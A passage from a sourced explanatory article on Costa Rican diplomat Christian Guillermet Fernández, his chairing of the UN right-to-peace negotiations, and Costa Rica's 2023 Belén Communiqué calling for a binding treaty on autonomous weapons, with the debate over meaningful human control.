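# Christian Guillermet Fernández and Costa Rica's 2023 push for a treaty on autonomous weapons

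## Guillermet Fernández's career and the stalled weapons talks

Christian Guillermet Fernández, a Costa Rican diplomat, helped present the Belén Communiqué as deputy minister for multilateral affairs. In this February 2023 text, Latin American and Caribbean states called for urgent negotiation of a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. By then, the main talks on these weapons, held in Geneva, had gone on for almost nine years without producing a treaty. Guillermet Fernández had also spent three years chairing a different Geneva negotiation, in which states could not reach consensus.

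### A career in human rights and UN diplomacy

Born in San José in November 1963, Guillermet Fernández studied law and international relations. According to *New Permanent Representative of Costa Rica Presents Credentials to the Director-General*, a September 2023 press notice from the UN Information Service in Geneva, his first post was in Costa Rica's Office of the Ombudsman, where he worked from 1993 to 1998, when the institution was just starting up. He joined the foreign service in 1998. From 2006 to 2008 he worked with the UN human rights office in Geneva and in Santiago, Chile, as its acting regional representative.

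Guillermet Fernández was Costa Rica's deputy permanent representative in New York in 2008 and 2009, when the country held a rotating seat on the UN Security Council, and he was also its political coordinator for Council business. He was deputy permanent representative in Geneva from 2010 to 2015. He returned to the ministry in San José as deputy director general of foreign policy in July 2015 and was director general from 2016 to July 2018, according to *Christian Guillermet-Fernández*, a short biography from CEPAL, the UN's economic commission for Latin America. After another period in New York from 2019 to 2020, he became deputy minister in April 2020.

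He kept that job through a change of government. When Rodrigo Chaves became president in 2022, he accused the outgoing administration of handing out embassies as political booty and removed several of its diplomatic appointees, as El Financiero's *Rodrigo Chaves criticó el ‘botín político’ con las embajadas* recounts. Guillermet Fernández, a career diplomat, stayed until June 2023, four months after the weapons conference, and then became ambassador to the UN in Geneva. At the end of May 2026, Chaves's successor, Laura Fernández, named Mario Zamora, a former security minister, to the Geneva post. By October Zamora was speaking for Costa Rica at the Human Rights Council, according to La Nación's *Embajador de Costa Rica dice en la ONU que los derechos sexuales*.

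None of these jobs was specifically about disarmament. His best preparation for the weapons talks was the three years he spent trying to get states to agree on a text about peace.

### The right to peace working group

In July 2012 the UN's 47-member Human Rights Council set up a working group to negotiate a declaration on the right to peace. States disagreed about whether such a right existed. Supporters cited the General Assembly's 1984 declaration on the right of peoples to peace, and many regarded peace as a precondition for every other right. Opponents replied that international law contained no separate right to peace. They saw peace as a goal that states would best reach by enforcing the rights they already recognised. Some also feared that a new right would undermine the UN Charter, which sets out when a state may legitimately use force.

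The group elected Guillermet Fernández as its chair by acclamation on 18 February 2013, after Ecuador nominated him on behalf of the Latin American and Caribbean states. He promised to work transparently, inclusively, objectively and by consensus, all within "the encompassing principle of realism", according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Open-ended Inter-Governmental Working Group* (2013). The draft before the group, written by the Council's expert advisory committee, had fourteen articles and covered disarmament, refugees, the environment, private military companies and conscientious objection to military service. Some delegations called it too broad and too vague. Others said they would not negotiate on it.

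Guillermet Fernández wrote a new draft, which he circulated in June 2014. It had four articles, none of which mentioned a right to peace. Article 1 entitled everyone to respect for human rights, "in particular the right to life", in a setting of peace and development. According to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the open-ended intergovernmental working group* (2014), he reasoned that states could move closer together on the right to life because they all already accepted it. The new draft brought the sceptics into the talks, and one delegation dropped its earlier opposition and said it was ready to negotiate. But the draft also annoyed the non-governmental organisations, which had wanted a declaration on the right to peace and saw no clear reference to that right in the text.

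The third session, in April 2015, was supposed to finish the work but didn't. On the last day, Guillermet Fernández presented a text in which Article 1 again included a "right to enjoy peace", but sixteen paragraphs of the preamble were still in square brackets, which the UN uses to mark disputed wording. In his conclusions to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the open-ended intergovernmental working group* (2015), he advised the Council to assess whether states could develop the right by consensus.

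Over the following months he met the objecting missions one at a time. *Analysis and Assessment of the Right to Peace* (Guillermet-Fernández and Fernández Puyana, 2016) describes these negotiations paragraph by paragraph. It is his own account, so it may be biased in his favour as chair, but it is specific enough to show how he worked. He often looked for an earlier UN text that already contained the disputed idea. When Canada, Australia and the United States objected to a paragraph on self-determination for peoples under foreign occupation, he showed them that the substance came from the 1999 Declaration on a Culture of Peace and moved the reference to that culture to the front of the sentence. They then dropped their objections. Elsewhere he cut the disputed words, including "eliminating the root causes" of conflict, which the United States disliked, and "substantial" before "resources".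 He also had to win over Costa Rica's own mission, which had objected to a line about present and future generations learning to live together in peace.

The title and Article 1 still had to be settled. For the article he went back to a softer verb, writing that everyone "is entitled to enjoy peace". He had argued in April that the main UN treaty on economic and social rights uses the idea of entitlement for rights that states realise over time. He also opened the preamble with a line, first proposed by Costa Rica, acknowledging that some countries and legal systems regard the declaration's contents as a right to peace.

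On 21 September 2015 he presented this package to the missions and told them they could accept it as a consensus text or reject it entirely. The United States, the European Union, Australia, the United Kingdom and South Korea could accept everything except the title and the notion of entitlement. Egypt and Indonesia disliked the new opening line, because a right that exists only in some countries is not universal. Iran objected to a list of counter-terrorism treaties. The missions came close to agreement but failed to reach it, mainly because they disagreed over what to call the text.

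Supporters then turned to voting. The Human Rights Council adopted a declaration on 1 July 2016 by 34 votes to 9, with 4 abstentions. Costa Rica co-sponsored it, and France, Germany, the United Kingdom and South Korea were among those that voted against it, according to the voting record in the UN Human Rights Council's *Declaration on the Right to Peace* (2016). The General Assembly followed on 19 December, by 131 votes to 34, with 19 abstentions. Article 1 of the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Right to Peace* (2016) begins "Everyone has the right to enjoy peace". The article is identical to the one Guillermet Fernández had offered in September 2015, except that the word "right" was restored.

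The objectors had not changed their minds. In the Assembly's committee debate, the European Union complained that there was no agreement on what peace meant, or on who would hold the right and who would owe the corresponding duty, Guillermet-Fernández and Fernández Puyana report in *The General Assembly adopts the Declaration on the Right to Peace*. Japan thought it premature to recognise peace as a human right. From the opposite side, 474 civil society organisations rejected the declaration because they thought it recognised neither the human right to peace nor its essential elements, according to the union federation Public Services International.

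In January 2016, Guillermet-Fernández and Fernández Puyana warned that adopting a declaration against the opposition of important regional groups would be a step backwards, since the 1984 declaration had drawn 34 abstentions but no votes against. After the vote they were more positive, and stressed that a good number of Western states had abstained on the subject for the first time. Their earlier warning seems the better guide to whether the declaration was a success. As long as Guillermet-Fernández held out for consensus, a handful of governments could keep one word in dispute. When supporters called a vote, they got the word but lost those governments' support. Supporters of new rules on weapons face the same trade-off, with more at stake, because the reluctant governments include some of those with the largest armed forces.

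In June 2018, at a Geneva workshop on the declaration, Guillermet Fernández was still urging states to settle its title and Article 1. The other speaker on his panel was Maya Brehm of Article 36, a non-governmental organisation that works on weapons. According to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights' *Summary of the intersessional workshop on the right to peace* (2018), she mentioned in her talk that states had begun to discuss increasing autonomy in weapons.

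### What the weapons talks were about

An autonomous weapon system selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates it, its sensors scan an area, its software compares the readings with a stored description of a target, and the weapon fires when the two match. The person who activated it may not know which object or person it will hit, or exactly when. A remotely piloted drone is different because its operator chooses each target. The definition does not require sophisticated artificial intelligence, and a weapon with a fairly crude sensor could meet it.

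Most proposals for new rules rely on the idea of meaningful human control, which requires that a person understand and influence a use of force enough to be responsible for it. It is hard to define how much is enough. An officer who approves every target a computer proposes, with two seconds for each and no way to check them, is formally involved but hardly in control. A commander who knows well how a weapon behaves, confines it to a small area for a short time and can call it off might have considerable control without approving each shot.

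Campaigners want to turn this idea into a treaty with prohibitions and regulations. *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, a 2023 Just Security article by Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, describes the design, which they attribute to the Stop Killer Robots coalition, the International Committee of the Red Cross and many states. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control or that target people. For other weapons with some autonomy, it would require states to ensure such control.

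Diplomats call a treaty or protocol of this kind a legally binding instrument. A state that joins it and then breaks it violates international law, but it does not bind states that stay out. A political declaration is not legally binding, though critics can later use it to embarrass the states that endorsed it. The right to peace text was only a declaration, yet states fought over it for years.

### The CCW and the consensus rule

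States have mainly discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a Geneva treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its parties regulate particular weapons by adding protocols to the treaty. Existing protocols restrict incendiary weapons and ban blinding lasers, and the latest, Protocol V, deals with explosives left behind after a war. New rules on autonomous weapons would most naturally become Protocol VI.

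Talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014. Since 2017 the treaty's parties have held them in a Group of Governmental Experts, which consists largely of government delegations. The Red Cross and campaigners also attend. The group reports to the parties, who decide on the next step. To get a protocol, the parties would first have to give the group or another body a mandate to negotiate one, and then agree on the text.

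At each of these steps the CCW works by consensus, so one objecting state can stop a decision that all the others support. The rule is defensible, because military powers are more likely to take part in talks where other states cannot outvote them, and rules on weapons matter most when the countries that build the weapons accept them. But it also lets a government that wants no new law block one for as long as it keeps objecting.

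The group did adopt eleven guiding principles in 2019. They affirm, among other things, that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles are not binding, and they mostly restate positions a government can hold while opposing a treaty. Docherty and Wareham, writing in Just Security, call them the last substantive agreement the talks produced.

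Docherty and Wareham also name the states they hold responsible for the deadlock. By their account, India, Russia and the United States consistently resisted calls for a binding instrument, and from 2021 a few military powers, above all Russia, repeatedly blocked proposals to move from discussion to negotiation. Docherty and Wareham advocate a treaty, and their description of the expert group as a "convenient talk shop" reflects that position. Still, the talks had produced no negotiating mandate by the end of 2022, even though the Non-Aligned Movement, which they put at 125 states, had backed a binding treaty.

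The talks stalled even though a group of states, including Costa Rica, had proposed a draft Protocol VI. Under the consensus rule, a draft can remain unadopted indefinitely. In October 2022, about 70 states delivered a joint statement on autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly in New York. The statement did not need consensus because it did not commit states that declined to sign, but for the same reason it could not give the Geneva group a mandate to negotiate.

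## The February 2023 conference and the Belén Communiqué

Four months after the joint statement in New York, Costa Rica tried to get its region to agree on a position. On 23 and 24 February 2023 it hosted the Latin American and Caribbean Conference on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons, the first regional meeting of governments on the subject. At the end, the delegates adopted the Belén Communiqué, agreeing to work together for a binding treaty. The communiqué had no legal force and left most of the hard questions about a treaty open, but no state outside the region could block it.

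### Organisers and venue

The government organised the conference with the Foundation for Peace and Democracy (FUNPADEM), a Costa Rican non-governmental organisation. They had worked together on autonomous weapons since at least 2021, when FUNPADEM and the ministries of foreign affairs, public security and science launched a national campaign called "For a country free of autonomous weapons". The project began under the previous president and continued after the change of government in 2022, when Guillermet Fernández also stayed on. According to Project Ploughshares' *Regional Conference on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), an advance notice from a Canadian peace organisation, the organisers hoped to revive the international debate and advance negotiations in the CCW and other forums.

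The delegates met in La Ribera de Belén, a district of Belén canton in Heredia province, near San José. The communiqué is named after the district, though many accounts give the location as San José.

The Stop Killer Robots coalition held its own global meeting in Costa Rica from 20 to 22 February, before the conference, according to *SGI Representative Speaks at Conference on Autonomous Weapons* (2023), a report by Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist organisation that took part in both events. Guillermet Fernández spoke at the campaigners' closing session (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

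The outcome was no great surprise. Before the conference opened, Stop Killer Robots (2023) had told readers to expect a communiqué calling for negotiations. On the morning of the second day, *Peru participates in conference on social, humanitarian impact of autonomous weapons* (2023), a report by the Peruvian news agency Andina, described Peru's goal in nearly the same words that the states later adopted. Diplomats had probably settled at least the communiqué's main sentence in advance, which would be normal for a two-day meeting.

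### Who came and what they heard

Nearly every government in the region sent representatives, and 13 countries from elsewhere came as observers: Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Ireland, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Russia, Switzerland and the United States. Russia and the United States had resisted a treaty in Geneva, but as observers in Belén they had no veto.

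The president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) made the most specific request. In *ICRC president statement to the Regional Conference*, Spoljaric Egger (2023) asked delegates to support a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and on those that their makers or users intend to target people directly. She wanted strict limits on all others. The ICRC calls a weapon unpredictable if people cannot sufficiently understand, foresee and explain its effects. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2023) later gave the example of a weapon that learns its targets while in use.

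Spoljaric Egger also reminded the delegates that many of their countries had helped create the Arms Trade Treaty and the treaty banning nuclear weapons. They had also helped stop the CCW from adopting weaker standards on cluster munitions, which would have undermined the existing ban. None of those achievements required a new CCW treaty. She did not name a forum for autonomous weapons, but she said the talks in Geneva had made too little progress in nine years and urged the states to agree on "a strong regional commitment" to negotiate.

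Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke by video. She too pointed to nine years of failed attempts to create rules, and she passed on Secretary-General António Guterres's warning about the humanitarian, legal and ethical problems these weapons raise, according to The Tico Times' *Latin America warns of the urgent need for autonomous weapons legislation*. Docherty and Wareham report in Just Security that she and the Red Cross president both backed a legally binding treaty.

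The Philippines, an observer at the conference, also wanted binding rules and had already joined Latin American states in proposing a binding protocol in Geneva. In the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs statement *Costa Rica Regional Conference on the Social and Humanitarian Impact*, its delegation said it was open to voluntary norms only to the extent that they brought binding ones closer. It expected the region to adopt a "resounding declaration".

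### Guillermet Fernández's part

Little is recorded about what Guillermet Fernández personally did at the conference, though it fell within his area of work as deputy minister for multilateral affairs. A photograph published with the Just Security article shows him and Maritza Chan, Costa Rica's ambassador to the UN in New York, presenting the newly adopted communiqué. The Future of Life Institute (2023), an American organisation that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, also pictured them in its newsletter. The newsletter wrongly gave his title as vice-director general for foreign policy, which resembles a job he had taken in 2015.

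At a conference in Luxembourg in April, Red Cross president Spoljaric commended "Vice-Minister Guillermet-Fernández on Costa Rica's convening role" (*ICRC President calls for new, binding international constraints*, 2023). This is decent evidence that people outside Costa Rica associated him with the initiative, but weaker evidence about who did the work, since she credits the country with the convening.

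The published accounts do not identify who first proposed the conference, who chaired its sessions, who drafted the communiqué or who persuaded any hesitant governments. Observatorio de la Política Internacional's *Boletín #93* (2023) is a chronology of Costa Rican foreign policy that two public universities compiled largely from ministry press releases. Its February entries record Guillermet Fernández discussing jobs and social protection at the UN's Commission for Social Development, but its multilateral and human rights sections do not mention the conference. The Philippine delegation congratulated a "Minister Solano", although the foreign minister that month was Arnoldo André Tinoco.

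Guillermet Fernández may have written the text, since it relies heavily on wording other states had already used and he had worked that way on the right to peace. But many diplomats draft like this, and Chan, FUNPADEM, ministry staff or another delegation could just as easily have written it.

### What the states agreed

The communiqué consists of a preamble and four agreed actions. In the preamble, the states first say that emerging technologies pose "concrete challenges to international peace and security" and note that the human role in war is now open to question. According to The Costa Rica News, they also call for a holistic understanding of how autonomy affects weapons and human control, which is needed to fully assess the ethical, legal, humanitarian and security consequences. Even a government opposed to a treaty could mostly accept this general language.

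In the communiqué, the states call it "paramount to maintain meaningful human control", both to prevent "further dehumanization of warfare" and to ensure individual accountability and state responsibility. Individual accountability means that a court can try a person for a war crime, and state responsibility means that a government that breaks international law owes reparation for the harm.

An autonomous weapon could weaken individual criminal responsibility even where state responsibility survives. Suppose a weapon kills a group of civilians in a way its operator could not have foreseen. A court might reasonably acquit the operator, though the state that deployed the weapon could still be responsible. Docherty (2023) argued at the conference, in *Expert Panel on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons*, that it would be legally difficult, and arguably unfair, to convict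 operators for acts they could neither predict nor control.

The states then invoke the UN Charter, human rights law, international humanitarian law and the Martens Clause. The clause is named after Friedrich Martens, a Russian delegate at the 1899 Hague Peace Conference. It provides that where no treaty covers a situation, people are still protected by custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. So a government cannot argue that it may use a weapon however it likes just because no treaty mentions it. The clause is relevant to autonomous weapons because no treaty deals specifically with them. But lawyers disagree about how much legal effect it has on its own, and it contains no test for which weapons are unlawful.

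A month later, Ibero-American leaders adopted a closely parallel statement that they said echoed Belén. Cumbre Iberoamericana's *Comunicado especial sobre el impacto social y humanitario de las armas autónomas* (2023) gives a fuller idea of this legal argument, linking the Martens Clause to three rules of humanitarian law. Distinction requires fighters to tell civilians from combatants. Necessity limits force to what a legitimate military purpose requires. Proportionality forbids attacks in which the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

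The states in Belén treated existing law as insufficient and wrote that the international community must respond by "developing and strengthening the international legal framework". This is their main disagreement with governments that accept that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons but see no need for a treaty.

In the rest of the preamble, the states recall their part in the Geneva expert group, the draft Protocol VI and the October 2022 joint statement. They also cite a January 2023 summit in Buenos Aires, where the region's governments reaffirmed their 2014 proclamation of Latin America and the Caribbean as a Zone of Peace. These references present the demand for a treaty as a continuation of positions the region already held.

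Then come the four actions. The states agree to:

1. work together to promote the "urgent negotiation" of a legally binding instrument that contains both prohibitions and regulations on autonomy in weapons systems;
2. take an active part in developing common positions that would move those negotiations forward;
3. strengthen their cooperation with international organisations, civil society and academia;
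4. keep talking among themselves, with a view to possible recommendations that they could promote in the CCW and "other multilateral fora".

The first action is the one campaigners quote. It commits the states to promote negotiations, but not to start them by themselves or to join any resulting treaty. The second could matter as much in practice, because thirty governments are much harder to ignore in a negotiation when they have an agreed position. But the communiqué leaves those common positions to be worked out later.

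### How many states endorsed it

Most accounts credit 33 states with the communiqué, but the figure is uncertain. In early March, ICRC's *Autonomous weapons represent an urgent humanitarian priority today* (2023) referred to "more than thirty States". The Red Cross president said 33 in April, and the organization's May statement gave 32. Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* (2023), a press release from New Zealand campaigners, credits 33 states with the call for a treaty but lists only 29 countries from the region as participants, omitting Dominica, Grenada, Nicaragua, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. None of these sources explains the difference.

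Latin America and the Caribbean have 33 sovereign states, and all of them belong to OPANAL, the regional agency against nuclear weapons, according to Mexico's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Communiqué of the Member States of OPANAL* (2024). If 33 states endorsed the Belén Communiqué, then the whole region did, which does not quite match Docherty and Wareham's "nearly every country". The four absent governments may have added their names without attending, or somebody may have used the size of the region as shorthand and others copied the number.

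Costa Rica seems to have counted Dominica, Grenada, and Saint Kitts and Nevis as endorsers of the Belén text, although they do not appear on the list of participants. *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes* (Varella and Acheson, 2023) reports that in November 2023 Costa Rica spoke in Geneva for a group drawn from the "36 signatories" of the Belén text, the Ibero-American statement or both. The Ibero-American summit has 22 members: 19 Latin American countries, including Nicaragua, plus Spain, Portugal and Andorra. If all 33 states in the region endorsed Belén, adding the three European countries gives 36. If only the 29 listed participants did, adding Nicaragua and the three European countries gives 33.

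The figure of 36 doesn't show whether Nicaragua belongs in the Belén total, because Nicaragua would be among the 36 anyway as a member of the summit. Leaving it out of the Belén total would give the Red Cross's figure of 32. Its absence from the conference could also be explained by a dispute with Costa Rica, whose foreign minister publicly criticised Nicaragua on 21 February, two days before the meeting opened, for stripping more than 300 people of their nationality. The total is therefore probably 32 or 33, and "more than 30" is the safe description.

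The communiqué was mainly the work of officials and diplomats, who normally act on instructions from their capitals. Peru, for instance, sent two career diplomats. Their governments had taken a position, but not at the level of presidents and prime ministers, so captions and press releases that refer to "leaders" make the conference sound too much like a summit.

### The reactions and the missing details

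The first reactions were warm, and most came from existing supporters of a treaty. The Stop Killer Robots coalition praised the states for "genuine political leadership in showing a way forward", and contrasted the communiqué with the voluntary American and Dutch texts of the same month. When the Geneva expert group met in early March, the Red Cross welcomed the text. Sri Lanka, from outside the region, also welcomed it and found the growing momentum encouraging (Permanent Mission of Sri Lanka, 2023).

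Article 36's *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023) is the most careful of the favourable assessments. Article 36 concedes that the communiqué sets no specific roadmap, but values it for committing states to a clear common goal, offering other regions a model and making political work outside the CCW look normal. The communiqué also brought in Caribbean states that had no seat in the Geneva talks because they had not joined the CCW.

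This last point seems the most important. The Red Cross president noted in her speech that many of the region's governments had supported a treaty before they came to Belén, so the communiqué probably changed few minds. But it turned separate national positions into a joint one and gave small countries outside the CCW a say.

However, the communiqué does not set a deadline, define an autonomous weapon, list weapons to ban or name a forum for the negotiations. Docherty told the delegates that committed states had negotiated strong disarmament treaties in 15 months or less, but the communiqué uses only the word "urgent", which sets no date for judging whether states are late.

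The states had a good reason to avoid a definition. They refer throughout to "autonomy in weapons systems", a phrase broad enough for all of them to accept. In May the chair of the Geneva expert group proposed a description based on what a weapon does without human intervention. The Red Cross reported that many states in the group liked this, but the group still could not agree. A regional meeting could easily have spent its two days on the same argument. Without a definition, however, two governments could both endorse the communiqué while disagreeing about whether it covers a given air-defence system.

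More seriously, the states agreed that a treaty should contain prohibitions but not on which ones. Docherty asked the delegates for the campaigners' two bans, which come close to what the Red Cross wanted. UNA-UK's *33 states call for urgent negotiation of new international law* (2023), a response from a British association that supports the UN, takes the word "prohibitions" to suggest that the states would like to outlaw systems that target people. Some of them surely would, but the wording doesn't establish it. A prohibition can also change very little. In May the Geneva group concluded that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. The Red Cross objected that this added nothing to existing law, which already forbids such use.

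The communiqué permits work outside the CCW but does not require it. It mentions "other multilateral fora" alongside the CCW as places where the states might promote possible recommendations. Some campaigners read more into the text than that. Amnesty International's *More than 30 countries call for international legal controls on killer robots*, published the same day, welcomes a "decision to work in alternative forums" beyond the CCW. Docherty had urged such a move because she saw no sign that the CCW would ever open negotiations. Mexico and Trinidad and Tobago also welcomed action elsewhere, notably in the General Assembly or the Human Rights Council.

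Costa Rica later used this latitude at both the General Assembly and the CCW. It told the General Assembly that it would present a resolution on autonomous weapons with Austria and Mexico, in line with what the states had agreed in Belén. In Geneva that November, speaking for the larger group, it described a CCW protocol as one way to reach a treaty. Other endorsers could use the same wording to insist on the CCW alone, where a single objection would be enough to block an agreement.

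## The case for a binding treaty and Costa Rica's disarmament record

Shortly before the regional conference, Guillermet Fernández told Stop Killer Robots campaigners in San José, "We cannot wait any longer." His government strongly wanted a legally binding instrument and wanted to move forward "right now", according to Human Rights Watch's *Digital Dehumanization Paves Way for Killer Robots*. The campaigners' meeting brought together 68 people from 29 countries and was the coalition's first in-person global gathering since the pandemic. A central theme was what they call digital dehumanization, in which institutions reduce people to data points and use the data to make decisions that harm them. The extreme case would be a weapon that kills anyone who matches a stored profile.

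Jacqulyn Kantack, a Harvard law student who took part, wrote that he also talked with members about Costa Rica's commitment and the political difficulties ahead. Costa Rica let non-governmental organisations make statements and sit on panels at the government conference.

At a conference in Luxembourg two months later, he stressed that a treaty would require a strong consensus on "human control", according to Article 36's *Luxembourg Autonomous Weapons Systems Conference 2023* (2023). Few of his other public remarks on autonomous weapons from his time as deputy minister seem to survive, in Spanish or English. The Luxembourg remark is a little at odds with his earlier one, since states at the Geneva talks had already spent nine years waiting for consensus. He may only have meant agreement among states willing to negotiate.

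Neither remark is an argument for a treaty. His government, the Red Cross and the campaigners make a fuller case. They broadly argue that a machine should not decide to kill a person, and that somebody must answer for each death, which requires human control. In their view, existing law was written for people and does not clearly require that control, and voluntary rules will not ensure it. Meanwhile, they say, armies keep putting more of these weapons into service.

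### The decision to kill

Costa Rica's foreign minister, Arnoldo André Tinoco (2025), told the UN General Assembly that "no algorithm should ever make life-or-death decisions". Earlier that year the country's ambassador had warned of machines becoming "arbiters of life and death", according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring group. Docherty gave the reasoning in Belén, arguing that a machine cannot understand the value of a life, so letting it choose a human target strips that person of dignity. She also feared discrimination, because even apparently neutral criteria such as weight or heat signature can reproduce programmers' biases, and a government could deliberately target people by skin colour, or by beards as a sign of young men of military age.

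But an artillery shell does not understand the value of a life either, and soldiers sometimes kill out of panic or revenge. If machines made fewer mistakes than people, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. Some supporters of a treaty concede part of this, including the Future of Life Institute. Its guide for diplomats (2024) accepts that more sophisticated weapons may eventually help armies comply with humanitarian law, though perhaps only after a long period of illegal and indiscriminate attacks. It adds that weapons that could tell people apart more accurately would also be more effective for committing genocide.

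The dignity argument probably holds for weapons aimed at people, but some governments don't share its moral premise, and it hardly applies to an interceptor that shoots down missiles. The worry about discrimination is more practical. It applies even to very accurate weapons, because with an abusive target profile they would be worse than inaccurate ones. Costa Rica's demand is also narrower than its slogan. André Tinoco asked for prohibitions and regulations on weapons that attack "without meaningful human control", which could still let software pick a target within limits that people set.

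### Who answers for a death

Docherty is concerned that a court might fairly acquit the operator, and also that victims of serious violations, who have a right to a remedy, would face numerous obstacles to suing the manufacturer. Meaningful human control, which for her includes predictable and reliable technology, is supposed to help. A person who activates a weapon under such control can foresee roughly what it will do, so a court can reasonably blame them if it kills civilians.

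Courts can already judge the decision to launch, so they could hold a commander responsible for recklessly releasing an unpredictable weapon over a crowded city, whatever the software did next. Judging that decision doesn't help when the commander took reasonable care and the weapon still killed the wrong people. This gap in accountability is not entirely new, since armies already have accidents of this sort with guided bombs. It would become serious if autonomous weapons made such deaths common.

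Ramos-Zaga (2026), in *Insuficiencia estructural del control humano significativo en armas autónomas*, argues that meaningful human control is structurally insufficient and that rules should move away from a human-centred model. If so, a treaty built on human control might leave a person to take the blame for a machine they could not supervise.

Costa Rica has since asked for stricter control. In April 2026 its diplomat Alfredo Pizarro Campos (2026) told the UN Disarmament Commission that no autonomous system should select or attack targets without "effective and verifiable human control". Verification would be very hard. Red Cross president Spoljaric pointed out in *Risks from the unconstrained use of autonomous weapons in armed conflict* that many remote-controlled weapons could become autonomous after a software update or a change of doctrine. An inspector might see no difference in the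 drone before and after. Spoljaric offered the possibility of such changes as a reason to act, but it is also a reason to doubt that anyone could enforce the rules.

### Whether existing law is enough

Docherty and Wareham argue in Just Security that humanitarian and human rights law needs an update because it was written "for humans and not machines". Their best example is proportionality, which depends on what a reasonable commander would judge at the time of the attack, using experience and common sense. Docherty doubts that programmers could reproduce that judgement or anticipate every situation. Outside war, police may use force only when necessary and as a last resort. Docherty thinks a machine could not talk a suspect into surrendering, as an officer sometimes can.

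Several military powers reply that existing humanitarian law suffices because it binds the people who use a weapon. A commander may not launch a weapon that he or she cannot expect to distinguish civilians from soldiers, whatever technology it contains. Governments can also review new weapons for legality before fielding them. Australia called such reviews a fundamental safeguard in a 2023 General Assembly committee debate, according to the United Nations record, but it also wanted the Geneva experts to draft prohibitions and regulations based on humanitarian law.

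This is the best argument against a treaty, and the Red Cross accepts part of it. Spoljaric said in Luxembourg that existing law limits autonomous weapons but that states disagree about the limits. A treaty could settle that disagreement among its members, but weapons reviews can't, because each government applies its own reading of the law to its own weapons and usually keeps the results private.

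Costa Rica has made the point less clearly. Pizarro Campos said that artificial intelligence in weapons raises questions international law "has not yet answered", and a few sentences later that humanitarian law demands human control. An opponent could fairly ask why states need a treaty to require what the law already demands. Costa Rica would have to answer, as Spoljaric does, that governments don't agree that the law demands it.

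### The voluntary alternatives

On 16 February 2023, a week before the Belén conference opened, governments published two texts that took a different approach. The United States proposed a political declaration on the military use of artificial intelligence, which the State Department described as non-binding guidelines on best practices. Under these guidelines, states would review weapons for legality, put senior officials in charge of high-consequence uses, train operators, test systems thoroughly and keep the ability to switch off any that behaved in unintended ways.

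The other text was a "call to action" from a conference in The Hague that the Netherlands hosted with South Korea. It warned that late adoption might leave an army at a disadvantage and that premature adoption might cause accidental harm. It invited states to write national frameworks and principles. The Dutch government listed 57 countries as supporters. Neither text required a state to give up a weapon or start negotiating a treaty.

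The United States issued a revised declaration in November 2023, and more than 50 countries had endorsed it by the end of 2024. The revision omitted the February draft's call for states to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Hague conference became a series, and about 60 countries endorsed a "blueprint for action" at the Seoul meeting in September 2024. At the third meeting, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, fewer than half of the countries attending endorsed the result, and the United States and China did not endorse it.

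There is a reasonable case for texts like these, since governments can agree on them quickly and better testing by a major military could prevent more deaths than a treaty that the same military ignores. Docherty and Wareham think these texts mainly let governments look busy and could even encourage more investment in autonomous weapons. The claim about investment is speculative, since armies were already investing heavily. The claim that the texts mainly let governments look busy looks stronger after A Coruña, where the United States could decline to endorse the latest one without breaking any obligation.

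In May 2023, the Geneva expert group set out non-binding limits. The ICRC later said these could form the basis of new international rules, but that states would need more specific and practical regulations.

### The cost of delay

When Guillermet Fernández said that Costa Rica could not wait, the UN had documented only one use of an autonomous weapon, involving Turkish drones with considerable autonomy in Libya in 2020, according to The Tico Times. The next month, Docherty and Wareham wrote that armies were already using weapons with autonomous functions in Ukraine, though that is a broader category than autonomous weapons. By August 2026, the ICRC (2026) no longer considered it an open question whether anyone would use autonomous weapons, and wanted states to concentrate on how to regulate them. It also warned that artificial intelligence makes the weapons far less predictable, particularly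 non-deterministic AI, which can respond differently to the same input.

Pizarro Campos argued that each capability deployed without a legal framework leaves less room to negotiate one. This seems right, because once an army has bought a weapon and trained people to use it, its government has a reason to keep that weapon out of any ban.

Moving early has risks too. In 2023 states could not agree on what counted as an autonomous weapon, so a hasty treaty might have banned useful defences or missed the most dangerous systems. The historical evidence for acting early is mixed. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had used them widely. They banned anti-personnel landmines after decades of use, so widespread deployment doesn't make a ban impossible, but by then landmines had killed or maimed a great many civilians.

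Setting deadlines has not helped much. In September 2025 André Tinoco urged states to conclude a treaty "before 2026", which, taken literally, gave them about three months. He was probably echoing the Secretary-General and the Red Cross president, who wanted states to finish by 2026. Automated Decision Research's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024) notes that the two jointly called for urgent negotiations in October 2023. States had still not begun negotiating when Tinoco spoke.

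### A treaty without the main military powers

If Russia, the United States, China, India and Israel stay out of the treaty that Costa Rica and its allies want, it would mostly bind countries that were never going to build many autonomous weapons. Docherty responds that a binding treaty can also influence governments outside it, and even armed groups, by stigmatising the weapon. This claim can be tested against three treaties that states negotiated outside consensus forums.

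The 1997 landmine treaty is the closest parallel. As Spoljaric observed, a person who lays a mine doesn't choose who will set it off or when, and the user of a mobile autonomous weapon may not know where it will strike. Although the United States, Russia, China and India never joined the treaty, production and trade of mines fell sharply, and the United States used almost no anti-personnel mines after 1991. But Russia has laid them extensively in Ukraine, and in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland moved to leave the treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

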